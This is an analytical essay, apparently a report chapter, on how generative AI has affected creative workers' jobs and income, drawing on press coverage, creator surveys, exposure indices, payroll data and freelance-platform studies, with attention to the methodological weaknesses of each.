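Journalists began reporting disrupted jobs as lost jobs soon after CVL Economics published its forecast. JoBlo's *AI could cost 200,000+ jobs in Hollywood over next 3 years* (2024) described the disruption as a possible loss of jobs, and C21Media's *Generative AI revolution could impact 200,000-plus jobs in US, survey suggests* said the jobs would be "lost or severely affected". TVBEurope placed almost all 204,000 in Californian film and television, although the study put only 39,500 there. In 2026, Moneywise still wrote that AI could eliminate more than 200,000 jobs by the end of that year.

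The forecast was about AI but not about job losses, whereas Politano's figure counted job losses that were not necessarily caused by AI and was later reported in stories about AI. The subtitle of Politano's article asks how much AI is to blame, and the article lists consolidation in Hollywood and production abroad among the other possible causes. Two days later, Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reported the same figures under a headline that blamed AI. The article points out that the losses coincide with the years since ChatGPT's release, but does not test whether AI caused them. In October, Marketplace's *What AI is doing to jobs in creative fields* (2026) introduced its radio item with Politano's total, again under a title about AI.

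With both changes made, the two numbers seem to show that AI had eliminated 200,000 jobs by 2026, as consultants had predicted. Neither CVL Economics nor Politano claimed that.

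## Surveys that ask creators what they have lost

Most illustrators, translators and novelists are freelancers, so payroll figures leave them out, and nobody counts the book covers that publishers no longer commission. Creators' organisations and universities have therefore asked creators directly. Across these surveys, between 12% and 58% of respondents said they had already lost work or income to AI. Some of this spread reflects real differences between professions, since photographers and translators sell to different clients, but much of it comes from who answered and how the researchers worded the question.

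### Losses so far and losses expected

The Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, ran one of the most quoted surveys in January 2024. It invited its 12,500 members and other authors, and 787 responded, or about 6%. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Larger shares, 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators, said AI had reduced the value of their income. The difference makes sense because people can earn less without losing clients if fees fall.

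Far more people expected losses than reported them, with 77% of translators and 78% of illustrators thinking AI would reduce their future income. Nicola Solomon, then the union's chief executive, led with these expectations when she presented the results at the London Book Fair. Publishers Weekly's *London Book Fair 2024* (2024) reported that she then denied the results showed panic, "because we asked about what's happening now". That is a fair defence of the 36% and 26% who reported losses, but not of the 77% and 78%, which are forecasts.

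Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, found a similar gap when she surveyed 258 published novelists between February and May 2025. 39% said AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. The title of the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* refers to the 51% who thought AI was likely to replace their work as novelists entirely.

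Other surveys asked mainly about the present. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) reports 283 answers from British creative workers, collected in two rounds for the CREAATIF project. Asked whether AI had improved or diminished various aspects of their work, 55% said it had diminished their pay. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 artists, mostly in North America, in which 54% said AI had diminished their income. In January 2026 the Association of Photographers, a British trade body, received about 600 answers from its 3,000 members, and 58% said they had lost commissioned work to AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

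Two Japanese surveys produced much lower figures. The Freelance League of Japan received 24,991 responses, more than half from illustrators. About 12% of respondents reported lower earnings because of AI, according to Amber V's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*. The newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 visual creators in spring 2026, and 22% reported a fall, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

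| Who answered | When | Answers | Loss so far | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators (Society of Authors) | January 2024 | part of 787 | 36% lost work, 43% earned less | 77% expect lower income |
| Illustrators (Society of Authors) | January 2024 | part of 787 | 26% lost work, 37% earned less | 78% expect lower income |
| UK creative workers (Katell and colleagues) | June–October 2024 | 283 | 55% report lower pay | |
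| UK novelists (Collett) | February–May 2025 | 258 | 39% earned less | 85% expect lower income |
| Japanese freelancers (Freelance League) | October 2025 | 24,991 | 12% earned less | 93% worry about losing work |
| Visual artists (Jiang and colleagues) | October 2025–January 2026 | 378 | 54% earned less | 61% see harm to their career's future |
| Photographers (Association of Photographers) | January 2026 | about 600 | 58% lost work | |
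| Japanese visual creators (Nikkei) | March–April 2026 | about 300 | 22% earned less | 49% expect a further fall |

Creators' answers about the future measure worry. PRS for Music found that 79% of more than 2,630 members worried about competition from AI music, up five percentage points from 2023 (Moore, 2026, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*). Yet PRS's collections rose in 2025. The members' fears may still prove right, and worry can have real effects now. One costume designer told Jiang and colleagues they planned to leave art for a PhD, and 6% of the Japanese creators in Nikkei's survey had decided to stop creative work or were considering it.

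### Who answers

Suppose an association asks 10,000 people whether AI has cost them income, 800 answer, and 280 of those (35%) say yes. If 10% of the 9,200 who didn't answer also lost income, that adds another 920 people. The true rate is then 1,200 out of 10,000, or 12%, about a third of the published 35%.

This happens if people who lost income are about four times as likely to answer as everyone else (23% against 6%). Such a gap is plausible when the invitation says the survey is about the harm AI does. In July 2026, for example, the Copyright Agency's *Call for responses to short survey on market impact of generative AI* (2026) encouraged the Australian society's members to fill in a five-minute questionnaire for an international study. The organisers asked for email addresses to reduce duplicate answers, but people who have noticed no effect of AI still have little reason to respond.

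The 800 answers alone are very weak evidence about the 9,200 people who didn't answer. The true rate would be 2.8% if none of those people had lost income and about 95% if all of them had. A pollster might report a margin of error of about three percentage points for 800 answers, but that accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and people who choose to answer aren't a random sample.

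A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of self-selection either. The Freelance League's 25,000 respondents also chose to take part, and its figure of 12% is about half the 22% that Nikkei found for similar trades six months later. Losses may have grown in between, but the two organisations also reached different people.

Jiang and colleagues checked portfolios to make sure that the people they recruited online were professional artists, but 343 of the 378 came through online communities, starting with the first author's social network. Of all respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it at work. The sample therefore probably included few illustrators who use AI to finish more jobs, so the survey can't show how common such gains are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that presenting the survey as a study of workplace impacts may have attracted people with stronger and more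 negative views.

Surveys can also miss the worst losses. If, in the example above, 500 people had already left the profession because they lost their work to AI, the association would no longer have their addresses. Counting them would raise the true rate from 12% to 16%.

Members of one organisation may also differ from the rest of their profession. Britain has about 50,000 professional photographers, so the 600 who answered are roughly 1% of them, and the association's membership includes students and photography agencies. Three-quarters of Katell and colleagues' respondents belonged to a union. Of the Cambridge novelists, 90% published through traditional publishing houses and only a tenth were self-published. Self-published writers compete most directly with AI-written e-books, so the 39% could be too low for fiction writers as a whole.

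### Why the client left

An illustrator usually notices that a client has stopped ordering but doesn't learn why. The client may have generated the pictures with AI, cut its budget or found a cheaper illustrator. Because AI is in the news every day, some respondents probably blame it for losses that a weak economy caused. Others blame something else for losses that AI caused, because a company that replaces its illustrator with software has no reason to announce it.

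Some workers have little doubt that AI is the cause of their losses, because clients send them its drafts to review. One translator told Katell and colleagues of being "no longer commissioned to produce work, but to review AI-generated content". Another respondent described the same kind of work and an income a third of what it had been more than ten years earlier. Generative AI can't explain all of that fall, because most of those years came before ChatGPT. Cheaper machine translation, which translators have competed with for much longer, may explain part of it.

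Survey researchers have long known that people remember striking events as more recent than they were, so creators asked about last year may report a client they lost two years ago. A lost client is also easier to remember than the small jobs done in the time AI saved.

Another problem is that some questions have no time limit. The Society of Authors, for example, reported how many people had "already" lost work, a share that cannot fall among the same people even if new losses stop. The share of photographers who had lost work was 58% in both 2025 and 2026, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work to generative* (2026). If members were counting every loss since AI image generators appeared, the unchanged figure would mean that few new people were affected in 2025. If they were counting only the past year, it would mean that just as many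 photographers lost work to AI as before. The same association had found only 30% in September 2024, according to 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*. A near doubling within a few months suggests that different people were answering.

### How much they lost

Most surveys don't ask creators how much income they lost, so a respondent who lost one €200 job counts as much as one who lost all their income. Readers can easily take "39% of novelists lost income" to mean that novelists lost 39% of their income.

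The Freelance League did ask how much respondents had lost. According to bne IntelliNews' *Japanese artist earnings drop as generative AI rises*, 9.3% of respondents lost between 10% and 50% of their earnings and 2.7% lost more than half. If the typical loss was 30% in the lower band and 75% in the higher one, the average loss across all respondents is about 5% (0.093 × 30% + 0.027 × 75%). This assumes that everyone earned the same before, and it ignores gains. Even so, it is the figure from these surveys that can best be compared with forecasts of lost revenue, and it is far below the 21–28% that consultants forecast for 2028. Nikkei's survey supports the split between the two bands, because in both surveys about a fifth of the people who lost income lost half of it or more.

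Wording can also change the answer within a single survey. In Katell and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents said AI had reduced their pay, but when asked about changes in contracts and commissions, only 15% said they were keeping less revenue. The most common answer to that second question was that AI had left commissioning largely unaffected. A campaigner could quote either figure, though respondents may have been thinking of falling rates in the first question and contract terms in the second.

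A survey can mislead even when respondents give amounts. The photographers' survey put the average loss at £34,900, up 142% from £14,400 the year before, but that average seems to come from about 29 people, fewer than a tenth of the roughly 350 who said they had lost work. PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", which must mean about £1.012 million given the dollar figure, and dividing that by the average gives 29. The 29 were probably people whose losses were large enough to put a number on.

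PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) multiplied the average reported loss of £34,900 by all 3,000 members to get a total of £104.7 million. That calculation applies the average loss to every member, even though 42% of respondents reported no lost commissions. The association's own press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), said that members' income was "down by 142%", which is impossible because income cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure was actually the increase in the average reported loss.

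Respondents' income rose by 10%. The same person could have both a 10% rise and a £34,900 loss to AI only if their income would have grown much faster without AI. A photographer whose earnings rose from £50,000 to £55,000 despite losing £34,900 to AI would otherwise have earned about £90,000, an increase of 80% in a year. More likely, a small group lost a lot while most of the others earned more or about the same.

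The reported 65% fall in licensed photographs has a similar flaw. It compares totals, which fell from about 1.8 million to 628,000. Dividing the totals by the averages per photographer gives about 171 photographers in the first year and 131 in the second, so part of the fall comes from fewer people answering the question. The average per photographer fell 54%, from 10,500 to 4,800.

### What surveys show that other data miss

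Despite these problems, surveys are the only source of data on much of the creative economy. Payroll counts and freelance websites do not include a novelist's agreement with a publisher or an illustrator's monthly order from a local magazine.

Surveys also show how losses spread from one kind of work to another. Collett (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, lists competition from AI-generated books and imitations sold under real authors' names among the reasons for lower income. Novelists also reported losing the copywriting and translation jobs that had paid for their fiction. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, so losing that side income, which book sales figures don't include, can end a career even if the novels sell as well as before.

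Some harms don't show up in income. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 33% of artists said clients or employers expected faster work. Others described recording themselves as they draw to prove they didn't use AI.

Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than its overall percentages. In Katell and colleagues' survey, 61% of freelancers said AI had reduced their pay, compared with 30% of employees. Both groups received the same questions, so a bias that raises both figures by a similar amount would barely change the gap between them. The employee sample was small, though, at 62 respondents.

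Companies that sell AI tools run surveys too. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) combined a survey of 1,433 creative professionals and creators with American job adverts and found "redistribution rather than replacement". Adverts for creative jobs rose over six months. But job adverts don't show whether illustrators have lost private clients, and artists who dislike AI are probably less willing to answer questions from Adobe. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had stopped using Adobe's software.

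### Which trades come first

The surveys and the measured data agree best on translators. In the Society of Authors' survey, translators reported more lost work than illustrators did. In the survey by Katell and colleagues, 86% of translators (about 33 of 38) said AI had diminished their job security, the highest share of any trade. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that translators on freelance platforms completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers earned more.

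Writers on these platforms had 2% fewer jobs a month and 5% lower earnings. That drop in earnings is compatible with 39% of novelists reporting losses. If 39% of a group each lost 13% of their income, the group as a whole would lose about 5%.

Illustrators' survey answers fit the findings of *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), a study of Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists share drawings. Illustrators there reduced their uploads most if they drew characters from series, such as Pokémon, that attracted many AI images. Fewer uploads don't necessarily mean less income, and some artists may have stopped posting because they feared that AI companies would copy their work.

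Survey answers and employment data differ most for performers. In Katell and colleagues' survey, 82% of the 80 people in the performing arts reported weaker job security because of AI, nearly the same share as among translators. Yet American employment in performing arts and sports has fallen much less than in film. One explanation is that performers also earn money from voice recordings and background roles, which software can imitate. One voice actor in the survey said clients now expected prices close to those of AI voices. Another explanation is that performers had insecure jobs long before AI and attribute some of that insecurity to it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

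### A better survey

An association could improve its figures by following up with some of the members who did not respond. In the example with 10,000 members, it could choose 200 of the 9,200 nonrespondents at random, then phone them and pay them for their time until nearly all had answered. If 10% of them reported losses, weighting the two groups by size would give an estimate of 12% for all members (0.08 × 35% + 0.92 × 10%). The margin of sampling error would be about four percentage points, much smaller than the 23-point error in the original headline.

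To measure change, researchers would need to survey the same people every year, including those who leave the profession. They should choose these people at random from a complete list, such as everyone who received a royalty payment in 2022, before ChatGPT. The questionnaire should ask about total income before it mentions AI, so that the topic doesn't influence who takes part or what they remember. With permission, researchers could check the answers against royalty statements and tax returns. They could also compare illustrators with a trade that AI affects less.

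None of the surveys in the table does all of this. The nearest approach uses general household surveys, which aren't about AI and so don't attract people who are angry about it. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* describes a study that combines payroll data with such surveys, which include freelance income. It compares earnings, employment and hours in artistic occupations that AI could affect strongly with those in less affected ones. Gallup also surveys working adults in general and found no fall in artists' earnings as a group, according to AI Productivity's *Gallup Analysis*. But that group is broad and excludes people who have stopped working as artists.

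Official records don't depend on creators' memories, but they have errors too. American tax returns show a rise in self-employment that surveys don't. *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?* used the complete set of US tax returns to test whether surveys were missing new freelance work, as many people assumed. It found that the rise came from low earners reporting more income themselves, in a range where a higher reported income brings a larger tax credit, and not from payments that companies reported making to freelancers. Tax returns alone could therefore show illustrators' income rising in a year when they sold fewer drawings.

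## Exposure indices applied to creative occupations

Survey results depend on who responds, and official records cover only the past. An exposure index avoids both problems because researchers can score an occupation from a written list of its tasks, without asking workers what they earn. CVL Economics and Otis College both used such scores, but a high score doesn't show whether workers in that occupation will earn more or less.

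### Scoring an occupation task by task

Three of the four researchers behind the best-known index worked at OpenAI. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They asked whether a worker of average skill could do each task in half the time or less, at the same quality, with a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). Each task received one of three labels:

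- not exposed, if the model would save less time than that or make the result worse
- directly exposed, if a chatbot alone would halve the time, as in translating or editing a text
- exposed with added software, if a chatbot alone wouldn't be enough but a program built around one would. This label also covers image generators.

Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three scores for each occupation. The lowest counts only directly exposed tasks. The main score also counts tasks that need added software, at half weight, and the highest counts both kinds in full.

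Suppose an illustrator's job consists of ten equally important tasks. A chatbot could halve the time for two of them, such as answering clients' emails and writing captions. Image software could do the same for another four. The last four, such as meeting an art director, would take as long as before. The illustrator's exposure score is 20% if the image-software tasks are left out, 40% if they count half, and 60% if they count fully. The calculation doesn't include the illustrator's fees or number of clients.

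People familiar with OpenAI's models rated the tasks, and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, rated them separately. The human and GPT-4 labels matched about two-thirds of the time. The researchers warn that their human raters came from few occupations and could misjudge work they didn't know.

Writers and translators had some of the highest exposure scores in the US economy. On the main score, human raters gave writers and authors 82.5% and interpreters and translators 82.4%, behind only survey researchers. On the most conservative score, interpreters and translators ranked first at 76.5%, and poets, lyricists and creative writers ranked third at 68.8%. Graphic designers were among the five occupations whose scores varied most, probably because image software helps with work such as posters far more than a text chatbot does.

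The raters had to imagine themselves as the worker, so a translator's score measures how much a chatbot would help the translator. The translator's biggest risk, however, is that a publisher will use the chatbot instead. A high score often goes with a high risk of replacement, because software that produces a good draft for a professional also produces one for the client. But a chatbot can help a translator without replacing them when the client can't judge the quality of the result, as with a contract in a language that nobody at the company reads.

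### Other indices and where they disagree

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored abilities instead of tasks. They linked advances in AI to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation and added up the results for each one. Eloundou and colleagues found that these scores had little relationship with their own once they accounted for other indices.

In *Generative AI and Jobs*, a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) asked 1,640 employed people in Poland to rate how far AI could automate tasks from their own occupational group. Experts reviewed a sample of the ratings, and an AI model used the results to score the tasks in the international classification of occupations. Each occupation's score, from 0 to 1, is the average of its task scores. But the survey's occupational groups were so broad that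 musicians were in the same one as engineers, doctors and teachers.

| Occupation | Eloundou and colleagues | ILO score | ILO category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators and interpreters | 82.4% | 0.59 | significant exposure |
| Authors and writers | 82.5% | 0.55 | significant exposure |
| Journalists | 100% (highest score, rated by GPT-4) | 0.54 | significant exposure |
| Graphic designers | | 0.49 | moderate exposure |
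| Photographers | | 0.39 | low exposure |
| Film and stage directors and producers | | 0.37 | minimal exposure |
| Actors | | 0.31 | minimal exposure |
| Musicians, singers and composers | | 0.28 | not exposed |

(Eloundou and colleagues' paper gives individual scores only for the highest-ranked occupations. The two scales measure different things, so 82% and 0.55 can't be compared directly.)

Both indices rate translators and writers as highly exposed, but they differ on songwriters. The American index puts lyricists in one of its most exposed occupations, while the ILO puts composers in an occupation it lists as not exposed, with the same score as waiters. PMP Strategy, by contrast, expected composers of background music to suffer some of the heaviest losses in the music industry. The ILO score averages these composers with wedding singers and orchestral violinists, whose work software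 can't easily replace, so it may not describe any of these groups well.

Other researchers measure what people do with AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, matches users' requests to O*NET tasks and estimates whether the AI is doing each task for the user or helping the user do it (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). Such an index excludes tasks that AI could do but that nobody gives it. Its weakness for creative work is that requests to one chatbot don't include the songs people make with Suno or the pictures they make with image generators. A request for a slogan also looks much the same whether it comes from a copywriter or from a shopkeeper who used to hire one.

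Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to build scores that wouldn't go out of date as AI improved. The index draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find many things easy that people find hard, such as advanced mathematics, and struggle with things that people do without thinking, such as walking through a crowded room. An AI model rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four factors:

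- how much people differ in their ability to do the task
- how much digital training data exists for it
- how much it relies on knowledge that people can't easily put into words
- how far the human brain's way of doing it is more efficient than a computer's.

Schaal's index gave management and science jobs the highest scores, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the lowest. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores, so each index accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Schaal takes the correlation as support for using AI models as raters, but the support is limited because both indices use the same list of tasks and AI raters, which may share misconceptions about a job. Schaal also reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Felten's scores and an index based on patents, which leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained.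 A forecaster who chose a different index could therefore reach quite different conclusions about who is at risk.

### From a score to a change in income

A high exposure score can affect income only if someone uses the software. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. Among workers whose employers did not promote chatbots, about 41% had tried them at work, but only 7% used them daily. In freelance work, clients' adoption matters at least as much as the worker's.

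The software then has to reduce the cost of the work. AI raised productivity by 20–60% in the controlled experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, but by 15–30% in field experiments. Eloundou and colleagues also expected real savings to be smaller than their ratings implied. Checking the software's output takes up some of the time saved. In the Danish survey, 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described were reviewing AI output or making sure its use followed the rules.

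A lower cost doesn't always mean a lower price, but if the price falls, clients may order more. The price elasticity of demand measures how much more buyers want when the price falls. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles orders. Below 1, orders less than double, and above 1 they more than double.

Suppose the subtitlers in a small country do 1,000 jobs a year. Each job takes ten hours at €30 an hour and costs €300, so they earn €300,000 in all. AI then halves the hours per job, and competition halves the price to €150, which leaves hourly pay at €30. If ε is the price elasticity, the number of jobs is multiplied by 2^ε. Since each job needs half the hours, total human work is multiplied by:

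*0.5 × 2^ε*

| Price elasticity (ε) | Jobs a year | Hours worked | Subtitlers' total income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7,071 | €212,000 | −29% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | €300,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 14,142 | €424,000 | +41% |

The subtitlers' exposure score is the same in all three rows. None of these indices includes an estimate of the elasticity, so they can't show whether a highly exposed group will lose 29% of its income or gain 41%.

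The elasticity of demand probably differs a lot between kinds of creative work. Subtitles are a tiny part of the cost of releasing a film, so cheaper subtitles won't lead distributors to release many more films. But a cookery channel that never paid for subtitles might order them in five languages at half the price. Gmyrek and colleagues cite banking as an example of elastic demand. When cash machines made branches cheaper to run in the 1990s, banks opened more of them and needed more tellers.

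Small changes to the example have large effects:

- If the price falls by only a quarter, an elasticity of 0.5 gives 1,155 jobs at €225 each. The subtitlers' income falls by 13% instead of 29%, but their hours fall by 42%, so the work might support the same number of people part-time or a smaller number full-time.
- If a fifth of the orders go to software with no human involved, every total in the table falls by a fifth. At an elasticity of 1, the subtitlers then lose 20% instead of nothing. How many clients would do this depends on how readily they switch from human to AI work, which is a separate quantity, the elasticity of substitution.
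- If AI reaches only half of the market, the 29% loss is about 15%.

Hourly pay may not stay at €30 either. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, technology can raise pay when it takes over the simpler parts of a job and increases demand for the specialist's work on the difficult parts, or lower pay when it lets more people do the specialist's work. A bilingual person with no subtitling training may now be able to correct a machine's draft, and will probably accept less than €30 an hour.

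### Exposed workers in Danish and American payrolls

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The 11 occupations they surveyed include journalists and marketing professionals, but not translators, designers or musicians. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't.

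Chatbot users earned about 9% more than non-users where employers encouraged the software and 4% more where they didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The estimated effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Daily users and people who said they saved over an hour a day did no better or worse.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no statistically significant effect on earnings in any of the 11 occupations. Marketing professionals, who write a lot of advertising copy, were among the heaviest users and reported some of the largest productivity gains. But the estimates for single occupations are much less precise than the average, so the study could have missed a loss of a few per cent among journalists.

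The comparison could also miss losses that affect users and non-users equally. If readers get their news from a chatbot instead of a newspaper's website, the newspaper may cut the pay of all its journalists, including those who never use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard consider such spillovers unlikely to be large, partly because almost none of the non-users said AI had affected their earnings. They also found that the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark remained stable at 20%.

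The American evidence is less reassuring for beginners, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026, and divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% after November 2022, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

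Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. It came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay hardly changed.

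This matches CVL Economics' expectation about entry-level jobs and the video editor's account in Otis College's study. But the main American results combine writers with programmers and customer service staff, so they can't show whether young writers did better or worse than young programmers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already followed different paths during the pandemic. The gap in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed groups fell from about 18 percentage points to about 8, too small to distinguish from chance, after the researchers accounted for education, interest rates and working from home. The role of education is hard to interpret because graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may have replaced the kind of knowledge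 people learn at university.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. If AI directly replaced beginners, we would expect a larger decline where employers promoted it, so another cause may explain much of the decline. But companies may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they had started using it, and the Danish comparison can't detect that. The Danish data also end 18 months before the American data, and the American gap widened during those months.

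Other studies from 2026 have mixed findings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Tucker found a similar pattern by age in US government records, while Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Yotzov and colleagues, who found that companies had widely adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment.

### What the scores can and can't predict

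The indices do best at identifying which groups AI is likely to affect. The decline among young American workers was concentrated in occupations with high scores. Schaal reports a correlation of more than 0.7 between Eloundou and colleagues' scores and how people use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Translators, who score high on both indices in the table, also stand out in the surveys of lost work.

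The ranking is less reliable among creative occupations. The ILO exposure scores are much higher for writers than for actors, yet in Otis College's data writers gained jobs and actors lost them. The decline in film production may explain some of the actors' losses.

The scores are much worse at predicting whether people will gain or lose. In the two most exposed groups of American occupations, employment fell by 11% among workers aged 22 to 25 but rose by about 10% among those aged 35 to 49. Brynjolfsson and colleagues came closer to identifying the direction of change by using Anthropic's data on how people use AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly had AI do tasks for them, but not where they mostly used it for help. Eloundou and colleagues had warned that their measure doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

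Exposure scores are also a poor guide to the size of a loss. Writers and translators score almost the same in the American index (82.5% and 82.4%), but PMP Strategy forecast a 20% loss for screenwriters and 56% for translators and adapters. Those forecasts may be wrong, but the index can't be used to correct them because it has no data on fees or clients. Gmyrek and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit on how much employment AI could affect if everyone fully adopted it. They note that people may reject some uses that are technically possible, such as evening news read by an avatar.

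The scores also don't predict when anything will happen. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast how fast AI would spread, and they asked raters to assume a model that could take in only 2,000 words. Today's models can process a whole novel, so the old ratings probably understate what AI can do for an editor. New evidence can also lower a score. Between 2023 and 2025, Gmyrek and colleagues reduced their scores for office tasks such as taking meeting notes, because experience had shown that people still had to do much of the work.

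Payroll data are a poor test of any of these scores for creative workers. The Danish records cover employees. The American sample covers only full-time employees and includes few companies with fewer than ten staff. Eloundou and colleagues suggested that AI might first make some jobs more precarious, for example by turning writers into freelancers, and fully automate them only later. If that happens, payroll data will show only the lost staff jobs.

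## Freelance platforms: writing, translation and image work after 2022

Payroll records leave out freelancers, but freelance platforms record their work in detail. On Upwork, one of the largest, clients hire people for short jobs such as a blog post, a logo or a translated contract, and researchers can see when each job started and often what it paid. Clients can switch to software between jobs without dismissing anyone. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article about one of the Upwork studies, explains that ordinary employment reacts later because contracts are rigid and most staff do a mix of tasks that software can't fully take over.

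Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) follows about 80,000 Upwork freelancers month by month. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) counts 1.2 million job postings on a large, unnamed platform. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) uses more than three million postings, also from an unnamed platform, sorted into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) has the most recent data, from 2.26 million Upwork contracts.

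| Study | Period | Work studied | Compared with | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | January 2022–April 2023 | Writing and editing | Occupations that ChatGPT affects less | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021–July 2023 | Writing | Data entry, audio and video jobs | Postings −30% |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021–July 2023 | Graphic design and 3D modelling | Data entry, audio and video jobs | Postings −17% |
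| Teutloff and colleagues | January 2021–September 2023 | 12 skill groups, mostly writing and translation | 45 skill groups that ChatGPT barely helps with | Postings −24% |
| Siddiq and Zhang | January 2021–March 2026 | The most exposed work (translation) | Work with no exposure | Contracts −7.0%, or −9.6% in the last year |

All four studies found that writers or translators lost work after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The estimates range from 2% to 30%, but the studies count in different ways, so they disagree less than that range suggests.

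### One estimate step by step

Teutloff and colleagues labelled each skill group with the help of an AI model and then checked the labels by hand. They called a group substitutable if a non-expert with a chatbot could do the job about as well as a professional. They called it complementary if the job still needed an expert but a chatbot could halve the time it took. They labelled the remaining groups unaffected.

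Their difference-in-differences estimate compares the substitutable groups with the unaffected ones. The coefficients they published are enough to work out the weekly number of postings in a typical group:

| Weekly postings in a typical group | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected skills | 183 | 215 | +17% |
| Substitutable skills | 192 | 171 | −11% |
| Substitutable skills, if they had grown like the unaffected ones | 192 | 226 | +17% |

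The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap between 171 and 226, or 24%. Less than half of that is a fall from the earlier level, and the rest is growth that writers and translators missed. (Teutloff and colleagues put the actual fall at 7% because they subtracted 17% from 24%, but their coefficients give 11%.)

Before ChatGPT's release, postings for the two kinds of skill moved roughly together, as the method requires. Teutloff and colleagues repeated the analysis with a made-up release date in May 2022 and found no effect. These checks make a coincidence less likely, though they can't rule out a separate shock to demand for writing that same winter.

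The estimate is also imprecise because only 12 groups were substitutable. Allowing for chance, the data are compatible with a fall of 10% to 37%. Each group counts equally whatever its size, so the 24% isn't the fall in the total number of jobs.

Clients cut back most on routine commercial text. Postings for "about us" pages fell by 59% relative to the comparison group, and those for property descriptions by 52%. Postings for blog writing, the largest group, fell by 20%. Those for fiction writing, editing and explainer video scripts showed no significant decline, and those for AI chatbot development nearly tripled. Teutloff and colleagues warn that figures for individual groups are less reliable than the average, but the ranking makes sense because a small firm can judge an AI-written "about us" page much more easily than a novel.

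### Why 2% is probably too low

Hui and colleagues found a 2% fall in jobs, much smaller than these figures, partly because their average includes many freelancers who had no work to lose to ChatGPT. In an average month, 82% of the freelancers in their data started no job.

In the same study, the share of writers who found any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to other freelancers after ChatGPT's release. That is a fall of about 7% from the average share of 18%, though the researchers put it at about 10%. Writers who did find work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these estimates imply that the number of writing jobs fell by roughly 11–14%.

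Siddiq and Zhang's 7% has the same problem, because just over half of their quarterly records show no contracts. If the loss was spread evenly across contracts, it was closer to 20% by a rough calculation. On this reading, the studies' estimates of lost writing and translation work fall between a tenth and a third.

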